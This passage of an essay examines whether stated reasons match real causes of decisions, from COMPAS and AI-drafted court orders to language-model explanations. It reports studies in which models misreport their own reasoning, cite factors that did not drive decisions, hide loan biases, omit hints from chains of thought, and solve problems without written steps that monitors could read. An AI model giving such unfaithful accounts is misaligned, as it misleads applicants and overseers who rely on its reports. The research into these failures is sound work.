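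After allowing for a nonlinear effect of age, Rudin and her colleagues found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race, except through age and criminal history. They showed that the scores can be accounted for without using race directly, but the actual formula might still include it, because their reconstruction, like ProPublica's, only imitates the model.

They also found that the curve contradicted the developer's description of how the score used age. If they are right, even the official account of COMPAS did not match how the score was calculated, and nobody had noticed for years.

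The number of inputs is in doubt too. Rudin's estimate that 73% of forms contain a mistake assumed more than 130 inputs. In 2018, Equivant (formerly Northpointe) said that the risk score uses only six of them and that most of the others assess what help a person needs. With six inputs and the same 1% error rate per input, about 6% of scores would involve a mistake. Knowing which six inputs are used would make it much easier for a defendant to check his score.

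### Two unexplained scores that failed in court

The Houston school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved students' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS kept the formula secret even from the district, which didn't check the scores. The district also told teachers that it couldn't correct one teacher's score without rerunning the whole analysis, which would be expensive and might change other teachers' scores.

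In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers to take their due process claim to trial because they had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. The judge rejected their argument that using the scores was irrational. The district could therefore have dismissed teachers based on a crude formula, as long as they could check that it had been applied correctly. The district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

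The judge also said the district could solve the trade secret problem by no longer using SAS's formula for dismissals, which would let SAS keep it secret.

In the Netherlands, a government system called SyRI combined data from many public agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model, partly because it feared that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It also did not automatically tell people that SyRI had flagged them. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI as a violation of the right to private life. The court found it could not verify how the system worked, or whether the government had done enough to prevent discrimination in the poorer neighbourhoods where it used SyRI.

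The court had reason to worry about discrimination. Dutch tax authorities used a different system to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and it was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, according to *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025). The authorities demanded large repayments from families who had done nothing wrong.

COMPAS was just as secret as the systems in Houston and The Hague, but it survived its court challenge. The courts applied different laws, so the comparison is limited. But the judge in Loomis could point to other grounds for the sentence, whereas the Houston teachers faced dismissal because of the score itself, and a person SyRI flagged might never learn that there was a score to dispute.

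### The withdrawn orders of 2025

Language models can supply a score and also write the reasons for a decision. In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers found invented material in them.

Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public education. According to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*, the order referred to people who weren't parties to the case. It also described harm at three universities, which nobody had alleged. Wingate replaced the order within days, called the mistakes clerical and wrote on 1 August that no further explanation was warranted.

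In October, after Senator Charles Grassley asked for an explanation, Wingate (2025) wrote in a letter that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to draft the order, and that the court had published an early draft by mistake. He added that the errors did not affect the "core legal reasoning or the ultimate judgment on the merits".

That defence creates a difficulty. A court that temporarily blocks a law must normally find that someone would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and some of the invented facts concerned harm. Either the first order depended on those invented facts, or it gave reasons that had played no part in the decision.

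The other ruling, by Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey in a suit by investors against the drug company CorMedix, contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Neals (2025) told the senator's committee that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's rules, and that this ruling too was a draft published by mistake. Neals had refused to dismiss the suit in the first ruling, and he refused again in the 60-page replacement, *Levon v. CorMedix Inc* (Neals, 2025).

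In both cases, the reasons changed but the result didn't. One innocent explanation is that the judge studied the case, reached a sound view and then failed to check a bad draft of the opinion. But the same thing would happen if the judge had settled on the result early and treated the opinion as paperwork. Readers can't tell from the published rulings which happened.

Both judges have since tightened their procedures. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, with printouts of all the cases it cites. Neals has put his ban on generative AI into writing. These measures should catch invented cases, but they won't catch an opinion that correctly cites real cases to support a result the judge reached for some other reason.

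### What judges may use AI for

The federal courts had no general guidance on such drafting until 31 July 2025, after both faulty orders had been issued. The interim guidance, described in a letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), warns judges against delegating decisions to AI, urges extreme caution with new legal questions and recommends that users verify everything the software produces. Judges should consider whether to disclose that they used AI, but disclosure isn't required.

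English guidance from October 2025 makes judges personally responsible for what they publish but doesn't generally require them to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. Since December 2025, California courts that allow generative AI have needed a written policy. Neither requires a judge to say whether the software was asked for an argument before or after the judge chose the result.

Judges disagree about how far courts should go in using AI. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that some judges and law professors think courts have more to gain from using AI than from banning it.

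Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would cover machine-generated opinions that a party offers at trial without an expert witness. The public could comment on it until February 2026. The rule wouldn't have helped Loomis even in a federal court, because the rules of evidence generally don't apply at sentencing.

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that help judges research and apply the law are high-risk, so Article 86 could give people a right to an explanation of a ruling that such a system influenced.

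### Experiments with judges and models

The best evidence on whether judges' written reasons match what influenced their decisions is an experiment Spamann and Klöhn published in 2016, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. They gave 31 American federal judges an appeal adapted from a real war crimes case. A general had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether his help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes.

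The researchers gave some judges a precedent that favored upholding the conviction and others one that favored reversing it. They also varied the general's character, which had no bearing on the legal question. He was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but they upheld one general's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other's. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and didn't mention the general's character. Anyone who read those reasons would have thought that the law decided the case. With only 31 judges, the size of the effect is uncertain.

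In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same materials to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It followed the precedent and ignored the general's character, as law students had done in another version of the experiment. Several other models mostly did the same. In the first version of the paper (Posner and Saran, 2025), the researchers prompted GPT-4o to decide like the human judges, but it still didn't.

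An opinion by GPT-4o that cited the precedent would therefore pass the test of changing the cited factor, at least in this case, while the judges' opinions failed it. But the experiment varied only two factors in one appeal, so it can't establish that the model's written reasons are generally faithful. Other researchers have tested that more directly.

Posner and Saran don't conclude that GPT-4o is the better judge. Law students follow precedent closely, but few people would make them judges for that reason. A judge who bends a rule to avoid an unjust result may be doing the job well. That judge should, however, say so, and the judges in the experiment did not mention what had swayed them.

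Posner described a later experiment in a lecture covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Judges and the model had to decide which state's law should govern a dispute, and the judges were again less consistent than the model, which followed the formal rules.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models with judges on criminal sentences. Every model came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. This test is easy to pass, although the paper treats the result as a sign of accuracy. If four judges give 2, 4, 6 and 8 years, their average is 5 and they miss it by 2 years on average. A program that ignores the case file and always answers 6 misses it by only 1.

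Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, asked models how ordinary people would understand legal texts, such as insurance contracts. The models' answers changed with the wording of the question and often differed from people's own answers. A judge who doesn't like a model's first answer may therefore get a different one by rephrasing the question.

### A good argument for a result already chosen

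Suppose a landlord wants to evict a tenant and sends the notice by email, although the lease requires a letter. In one line of cases, courts insist on the exact form, while in another they accept any notice the tenant actually received. The judge feels sorry for the tenant and asks a language model to draft an opinion in her favor. The draft cites the strict cases, explains why form matters and responds politely to the opposing view. The citations are real, and the appeals court agrees with the opinion.

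Every sentence in the opinion may state the law correctly, even though the judge decided the case out of sympathy. If the judge had sympathized with the landlord, the same model could have written an equally good opinion citing the other cases.

Judges could always ask a clerk to draft an opinion supporting a result they had already chosen. But a clerk who spends three days failing to find support for that result may come back and say so. A model produces a draft in a minute and is less likely to report that it found no support, so the judge may lose the warning that the result is hard to justify. One easy precaution is to ask for the best opinion for each side before choosing. This makes the judge compare the arguments, though she could still pick the winner out of sympathy.

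A judge may also ask the model who should win and adopt both its answer and its draft. The reasons in the opinion are then the model's explanation of its own answer. The judge may sincerely agree with them without knowing what produced that answer.

### The case for justification

Many lawyers don't find this alarming, because they never read a judge's opinion as a report of what went on in her mind. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between discovery, how someone arrives at an idea, and justification, the argument for accepting it. People expect a judge to give facts, legal rules and an argument that connects them, not to describe which neurons fired or how her mind wandered during the hearing. Górski thinks they should expect the same from a bank that uses a scoring model.

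Górski compares the model to an expert witness. A Polish court may follow an expert's opinion, and usually does, but it can't justify its judgment merely by writing that the expert decided. Likewise, a bank should have to explain why the score is a good reason to refuse this loan. Górski also points to studies in which lawyers saw the output of explanation methods, such as text with the influential words highlighted, and weren't sure how to use it.

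This helps someone who wants to contest a decision. If Marta learns only that her university lowered her score by 110 points, she knows the cause but not whether the lender is allowed to consider it. A lender that had to justify the deduction would have to argue that other graduates' defaults are relevant to her finances, and she could respond to that argument.

But her lender would probably prefer to justify the refusal by her income, and she could rebut that argument and be no better off. A right to a justification protects her only if the lender has to justify its decision on the grounds it actually used.

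Górski suggests that a language model could write justifications from the loan file and the output of explanation methods, but he worries that the justifications would only seem convincing. He proposes adding logical rules written by people who know how the scoring system works. This would tie the justification to the cause of the decision, provided that the explanation methods are right.

Prajescu and Confalonieri favor software that reasons with explicit arguments. One such approach represents a precedent as three rules. In a dispute over late rent, the first rule would let a landlord evict a tenant who pays late, the second would protect a tenant whose landlord has long accepted late payment, and the third would give the second priority when the two conflict. The landlord could then challenge a specific step, for example by arguing that two months isn't "long".

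If the software decides by applying these rules, the argument is both the justification for the decision and its cause. If a neural network decides and the rules are used afterwards to produce a matching argument, that argument is a post hoc explanation. The approach therefore avoids the dispute only for decisions whose rules people can write down in advance.

### When the actual motive decides

Under some laws, courts may have to decide whether a stated reason is the true one. In American employment law, a worker who claims discrimination can often start with fairly thin evidence. The employer must then offer a lawful reason, and the worker may try to prove it is a pretext, meaning a false reason that hides the real one. The Supreme Court set out this procedure in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The company said it had refused to rehire Percy Green, a black mechanic and civil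 rights activist, because he took part in an illegal protest against it. The Court accepted that this could be a lawful reason, but held that Green must have a chance to show it wasn't the real one, for instance with evidence that the company had rehired white workers who did comparable things.

*McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995) shows even more clearly that a good justification can be irrelevant to why a decision was made. A newspaper dismissed a 62-year-old employee, who sued for age discrimination. During the case, the newspaper discovered that she had copied confidential documents and said it would have fired her for that. The Supreme Court assumed this was true but still let her claim go ahead, because the newspaper "could not have been motivated by knowledge it did not have". The discovery could, however, reduce what she recovered.

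Under a similar rule, dating from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts may uphold a government agency's decision only on the grounds the agency itself gave. By contrast, an appeals court can usually uphold a trial court's judgment for a reason the trial judge never mentioned.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court went further and asked whether those grounds were genuine. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal records showed that Ross had wanted the question since he took office, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it.

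The Court found that the evidence could support a lawful decision to add the question, but it sent the matter back, by five votes to four, because the stated reason seemed "contrived". Chief Justice Roberts wrote that accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of requiring agencies to explain themselves. The government dropped the question soon afterwards.

Such rulings are rare. Roberts also wrote that officials may have unstated political motives alongside a genuine stated one, and courts normally don't question officials about their thinking. An unusual set of internal documents persuaded the Court, which would never have seen them if it had judged the explanation by its quality alone.

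Górski's view therefore fits some legal questions well and others badly.

| Legal question | Is a good justification enough? |
|---|---|
| Did the trial judge reach a legally correct result? | Usually, and the appeals court may supply a better one |
| Did the judge punish the defendant for his race? | No |
| Can a government agency's decision stand? | No, the agency must have given that reason itself, and it must not be contrived |
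| Did the employer dismiss her because of her age? | No, not even if it later finds a good reason |
| Does a lender's adverse action notice give the right reasons? | No, it must name the factors the lender actually used |

The same decision can raise both kinds of question. Loomis could ask whether six years of confinement was a defensible sentence for his crimes, and whether his gender had added to that sentence through the score. The trial judge's list of other factors is a good answer to the first question, but it doesn't show whether gender affected the sentence.

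When judges draft with a chatbot, their saved prompts may provide the first convenient record of whether the decision came before the reasons. A prompt asking for "an opinion in favor of the tenant", sent before the hearing, would reveal more than the finished opinion. But litigants will rarely see such prompts, because American courts have long refused to let parties question judges about how they reached a decision and would probably protect their prompts in the same way.

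## Reasons written by language models

A judge can ask a chatbot to write an opinion supporting a result the judge has already chosen, and a lender can ask one to write a letter explaining a refusal. Some lenders and clinics could also let a language model make the decision. The model would then give reasons in plain sentences, with no comparison file or separate calculation, and they would usually sound sensible. Neither the applicant nor the lender could tell from those sentences whether they describe what led to the decision.

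### How the text comes about

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It runs all the text so far through a neural network, which gives every possible next token a probability. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose a lender gives a model Marta's file and asks for a decision followed by a reason. The model writes "Refuse", then produces the reason by continuing a text that contains her income of $38,000 and the refusal. In the letters and articles it was trained on, refusals of people with modest incomes often mention insufficient income, so the model is likely to give that reason whatever led to "Refuse".

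The account could be accurate, because the network can reuse some of what it computed while reading the file. But no step in the procedure looks up the calculation behind "Refuse" and translates it into English. Training rarely corrects a false account, since the trainers don't know the true one. They can reward explanations that people like, but this may make false accounts more common. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports evidence that training with reward models, which are programs that score a model's responses, makes the responses less faithful.

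In a chain of thought, a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought. The model computes its answer partly from these written steps, so they can affect the answer, which an explanation written afterwards can't do. But the model can also draw on the whole file at every step. If Marta's university makes a refusal more likely, it can influence whether the model calls her debts "manageable" or "heavy", even if the text never mentions the university.

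### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) were able to compare a model's explanation with its calculation. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable imitation of the model's network and traced which of its parts contributed to each answer. They then suppressed the matching parts of the real model to see whether its output changed as they had predicted from the imitation.

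When asked for 36 + 59, the model ran two calculations side by side. One estimated the sum at about 92 by adding, roughly, a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other found only the last digit, using a memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the method taught in school, but the trace showed no sign of it. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add by a different process, so its explanation need not match how it adds.

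A test that only changes the numbers would not have revealed this mismatch, because both methods give 95. Such a test could not tell Alice's two banks apart either.

A chain of thought can also misreport how a model reached its answer. The researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it couldn't work out directly. When the user said they had got 4, the model worked backward, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Whenever the researchers suggested a different answer, the reasoning arrived at that one. Without a suggestion, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, it did compute the root, and a wrong suggestion didn't change its answer.

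These cases show that a written reason can differ from the calculation, but they don't show how often this happens. Tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present their successes.

### Changing one line of a loan file

A lender can check many decisions for mismatches between the stated reason and the real one without tracing how the model reached them. Suppose it wants to know whether its language model uses applicants' ZIP codes. A tester copies the file of an applicant who spends 41% of her income on debts and changes only the ZIP code. The model refuses the original, giving the reason that 41% is too high, but approves the copy, giving the reason that her excellent payment record outweighs her debts. Neither explanation mentions the ZIP code, which was the only difference between the files.

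One such pair proves little, since a language model can give different answers to the same file on different runs. The tester therefore repeats the comparison on 2,500 files, always moving the applicant from the first area to the second. Suppose the decision differs within 320 pairs. If the ZIP code had no effect, about half of these would favor each area. Instead, the model approves only the second version in 200 pairs (*D*⁺) and only the first in 120 (*D*⁻). A standard statistic, McNemar's test, compares the two numbers:

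$$\frac{(D^+ - D^-)^2}{D^+ + D^-} = \frac{(200 - 120)^2}{320} = 20$$

Chance alone would produce a value this high about once in 130,000 tests. The ZIP code changes the approval rate by 80 in 2,500, or 3.2 percentage points.

The tester then reads the reasons in the 320 pairs and counts how many cite the ZIP code as a ground for the decision. Merely repeating the address doesn't count. Comparing the two results gives four possibilities:

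| | The reasons cite the factor | The reasons don't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing it changes decisions | Probably a true reason | A cause the reasons leave out |
| Changing it has no effect | Probably a false reason, unless something else was enough for the decision by itself | No sign that it matters |

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) measures both what a model decides and how strongly it leans toward approval, because a factor can matter without reversing a decision. It uses names to signal race on mortgage applications and controls for income, loan amount and location.

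In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a test like the ZIP code one on seven language models, using 2,500 synthetic loan applications. A language model read 30 sample applications and proposed attributes that might affect decisions, and software then wrote two versions of each application for every attribute. The researchers counted an effect as hidden if the models cited the attribute in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

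| Applicants whom the models favored | Models with a hidden effect | Difference in approval rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| People with good English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| People who wrote formally | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Ethnic minorities | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Religious minorities | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |

Adding one sentence about a loan applicant's religion could change the decision of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model. In the pair of applications the researchers published, the debt-to-income ratio was the same, but the model treated it as an insurmountable problem when refusing one and as outweighed by other strengths when approving the other. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where its decision changed.

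The effects are small, and most applicants would have got the same decision either way. The direction of the effects is also uncertain, because changing one attribute in a realistic text can change others. A program that checked for this rejected 42% of the proposed attributes, and it may have missed some flawed ones. But the omissions are hard to dispute. The researchers counted an attribute as cited even when the model wrote that it was irrelevant, so if anything they undercounted the omissions.

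That leniency matters for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In loan cases it tended to add that such facts were "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". That claim also needs to be tested, and Arcuschin and colleagues write that the underlying biases still exist in Grok's university admissions decisions.

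### Hints in exam questions

Researchers developed this kind of test on exam questions, where they could plant a cause for the model's answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or sample questions in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the cues shifted the models' answers and that the chains of thought didn't mention them.

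Those were ordinary models prompted to reason step by step. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, including the user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so the detail in an explanation was not evidence that it was true.

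Chua and Evans found that the same Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The difference between this 59% and the earlier 39% suggests that the result depends on the cues, so none of these figures should be treated as a fixed property of a model. Reasoning training may help less in lending than in exams. Arcuschin and colleagues compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with a counterpart that lacked such training and found the same number of hidden biases in their loan decisions.

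Young extended the hint test to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. When a hint had changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A model's developer and training predicted this rate better than its size did. In earlier work, Young had found that three ways of judging whether a model acknowledged the hint gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 hint-influenced answers.

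Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. An applicant normally sees text like the final answer, so a lender that keeps only the refusal letter and deletes the chain of thought may destroy the only text in which the true reason appeared.

### Taking away the stated reason

The hint studies test whether the stated reasons include a real cause, while several recent studies in medicine and law test whether a stated reason had any effect.

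*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) reports a test of the reasons language models give for finding patients ineligible for a clinical trial. If a patient's only obstacle is poor kidney function, the model should find her eligible when given a copy of her record with normal kidney function. When researchers removed all the stated obstacles from the records, the best of the ordinary language-model systems, using GPT-4.1, reversed its decision in 65.0% of cases. A similar system using the newer GPT-5 did so in 59.5%, and a third system in 48.9%.

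Some failures may be due to contradictions in the edited records, since another language model checked for these and could have missed some. Still, a patient who spent months correcting the stated problem could easily be turned away again, as Marta was after a year in her second job.

A language model may cite a law that had little effect on its verdict. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes an experiment with seven models in which researchers kept the facts of a case but replaced the governing statute or precedent with an unrelated one. When asked to justify a verdict, the models named the correct statute or precedent in 66.7% to 100% of their responses. Yet replacing it changed the verdict in at most 21.7% of cases on one set of American legal questions, and in 30.0% to 76.7% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the U.S. Supreme Court.

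A low figure isn't always a fault. A lawyer who found a fishing statute attached to a rent dispute would ignore it and decide on other grounds. But then the statute didn't settle the case, so a reader who takes the citation as the basis for the verdict is mistaken. The models could match a case to its statute without using the statute to decide the case.

Afolabi and colleagues deleted single steps from chains of thought on medical questions. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed, and removing a step improved answers about as often as it harmed them, according to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026). The 10% probably understates how much the reasoning mattered, because two steps can state the same fact, and deleting one leaves the other.

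Doctors can't take a model's accuracy as a sign that its stated reasons are true. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tests models for clinical use by deleting the medical concepts they cite, and warns that a model can answer correctly while citing concepts that don't determine its answer. For example, a model might identify pneumonia from a cough and fever but cite a blood test that made no difference.

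It also matters whether a language model knows the outcome before it writes the reasons. *JPO* (2026) used written reasoning to train a model that predicts criminal judgments. To produce that reasoning, it first gave a language model each case with the actual judgment and asked for the reasons, but the language model argued backward from the outcome. When the language model was told to reason forward from the facts, the prediction model trained on the results responded more often to changes in decisive facts, such as the quantity of drugs. A lender that gives a model a refused application and asks it to explain the refusal is repeating the setup that led to backward reasoning.

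### When written reasoning is informative

A chain of thought is most informative when the model can't do the task without it. Suppose a model has to convert each of an applicant's 14 debts into a monthly payment and add them up. If it can't do this without writing down the intermediate results, it has to write them down and use them. A reader can then check the sum, and changing one of the written payments should change the total.

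Even so, Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the reasoning a model needs for a task may leave out other things the model uses. For example, the total may be correct and affect the decision, while the applicant's name affects whether the model considers that total too high.

An incomplete account can still be useful. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that reading a model's chains of thought reveals more about its behavior than watching only its actions, and that longer chains usually reveal more. Chen and colleagues found that longer chains were less faithful about one planted hint, but the two findings are compatible because a long text can omit the hint and still reveal much else. For a lender, a reason that a model writes down is worth investigating, especially if it is unlawful. The absence of such a reason is much weaker evidence that it played no part in the decision.

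Some explanations written after the answer are also at least partly accurate. Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances and gave as its reason that she probably had preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The trace supported this explanation. Parts of the network associated with preeclampsia were active before the word appeared, and suppressing them changed the suggestion to decreased appetite, a symptom of the rival diagnosis. However, this was a single textbook case, and the explanation didn't mention that the pregnancy counted for far more than most of the symptoms, which the trace also showed.

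Models also have some limited self-knowledge. Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. Lindsey and colleagues found parts of a network that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones and so help the model decline questions it can't answer. But recognizing whether it can name the capital of Texas is different from knowing how it added 36 and 59. A letter explaining a refusal requires the second kind of knowledge, which people often lack too.

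Language models now need written steps for fewer tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, reported this month in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. One of its measures is how hard a math problem a model can solve without writing anything down. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes.

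In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) trace models' growing ability to reason without writing partly to better basic training. This ability improves as a model gets better at predicting text, and some changes to the network's design also improve it.

Deciding on an ordinary loan file, with a dozen figures and a few dates, is probably easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem. A current model could therefore decide without a chain of thought, and it may not need the reasoning it writes. The argument that written steps must be faithful because the model needs them is weakest for routine decisions like this, which lenders make by the thousand.

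### What a lender or clinic should do with such reasons

If a language model makes the lending decision, neither its explanation nor its assurance that the explanation is right proves which factors Regulation B requires the lender to report. The lender has to test the explanation by changing the stated factors and seeing whether the decision changes, and also look for factors that the explanation omits. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) also proposes comparing the explanation with SHAP values, and treats a disagreement as a warning. A disagreement doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong, because the SHAP values may themselves be misleading.

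Prevention is easier for some factors, because a model can't directly use a name or ZIP code it never receives. Removing these isn't enough if the file contains a letter from the applicant, since good English and a formal tone also raised approval rates without appearing in the model's stated reasons. A lender could put the relevant figures into fixed fields and leave the letter out.

The lender should also generate the reasons when the decision is made and store them with the chain of thought. If it waits until an applicant asks, the model may have been updated, and the explanation would then come from a model that didn't make the decision.

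A safer option for lenders is to let a conventional scoring model decide and use the language model only to word the letter. The letter's accuracy then depends on what the language model is given. Marta's application lost points mainly because of her university and none because of her income. If the language model is given only her file and the refusal, it has to guess the reason, and low income is an obvious guess. Her false letter could easily have come about this way. If the model is given a list of the points lost for each reason and told to use nothing else, a simple program can check that every reason in the letter is on the list and that the largest one is included.

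The letter still can't be more accurate than the list. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found in tests on credit data that the feature LIME ranked first came eleventh under SHAP. A language model would write an equally fluent letter from either ranking.

A doctor can check the reasoning in a model's written rationale. If the model recommends stopping a drug because the patient's potassium is too high, she can look up the result and judge whether it justifies stopping. This protects the patient from an invented lab value or a bad inference, even if the rationale doesn't reflect how the model reached its recommendation. It does less against omissions, because the rationale may not mention other factors that influenced the recommendation, such as the patient's age or the tone of an earlier doctor's notes.

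Before adopting the system, a hospital can test for that by changing such details in a few thousand old records and counting how many recommendations change. Patients cannot do this because they have no copy of the system on which to try a different version of their record. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) also notes that patients often find medical answers from language models trustworthy and empathetic.

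## How people judge explanations, and whether people's own reasons are truer

People sometimes respond to the mere presence of a reason, whatever its content. In a study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, a researcher asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a library copying machine. The researcher gave no reason, a real one ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favor counted as small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the researcher had more.

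| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favor | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Big favor | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

For a small favor, the empty reason worked about as well as the real one. For a big favor, the empty reason made no difference, and even the real reason's advantage could be due to chance. The study had 1,514 citations by March 2024, according to the blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), but the effect of the empty reason depends on five people out of 15. In a partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), people at a copier did pay attention to the reason, and agreed less often when it was something the researcher could control, such as not wanting to wait.

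A refused loan is more like the big favor, so Marta has good cause to read her letter closely. Doing so would help her notice if the reason it gives is empty, but not if the reason is specific and false.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations in software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw real ones, such as a statement that the app used age, weight and height to calculate a minimum calorie intake. The other ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that they should enter these details because the algorithm took them into account.

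Four people in each of the two groups given explanations chose the salad, while nobody in the group without explanations did. Eight of the ten people who saw empty explanations agreed that these had made the algorithm easier to understand, as did nine people who saw real ones. The groups were tiny, and everyone had a background in IT. Both sets of explanations also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people who chose salad after empty explanations said they wanted the best result, so the promise may have persuaded them more than the empty reason did.

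Some bad explanations make people trust software less. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the software's prediction when it came with a bogus explanation. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Judging software this way is risky because an accurate network may rely on patterns that look odd to a person. It also gives developers a motive to make explanations look sensible, whether or not they are faithful.

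### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when software explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the software in these studies was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people follow it would have improved their results. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with explained advice, while the software alone was right 87% of the time.

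Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and software were about equally good. People judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and ended up with about 100 in each condition. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the software 84%. People who saw the software's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the most influential words highlighted were right 88% of the time. Explanations brought no significant benefit on the other tasks either, even when a researcher wrote them by hand.

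In general, explanations made people more likely to accept the software's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Suppose the software is right in 84 cases out of 100, and explanations lead people to accept 2% more of its right answers and 10% more of its wrong ones. People then gain about 1.7 correct decisions and lose 1.6. On the book reviews, however, one type of explanation helped people when the software was wrong. Most of its mistakes there were easy to see, so people may have learned to rely on it less.

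Even a perfectly faithful explanation can make errors harder to catch. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some saw the formula, and others saw only its estimates. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the formula corrected this error less than people who didn't.

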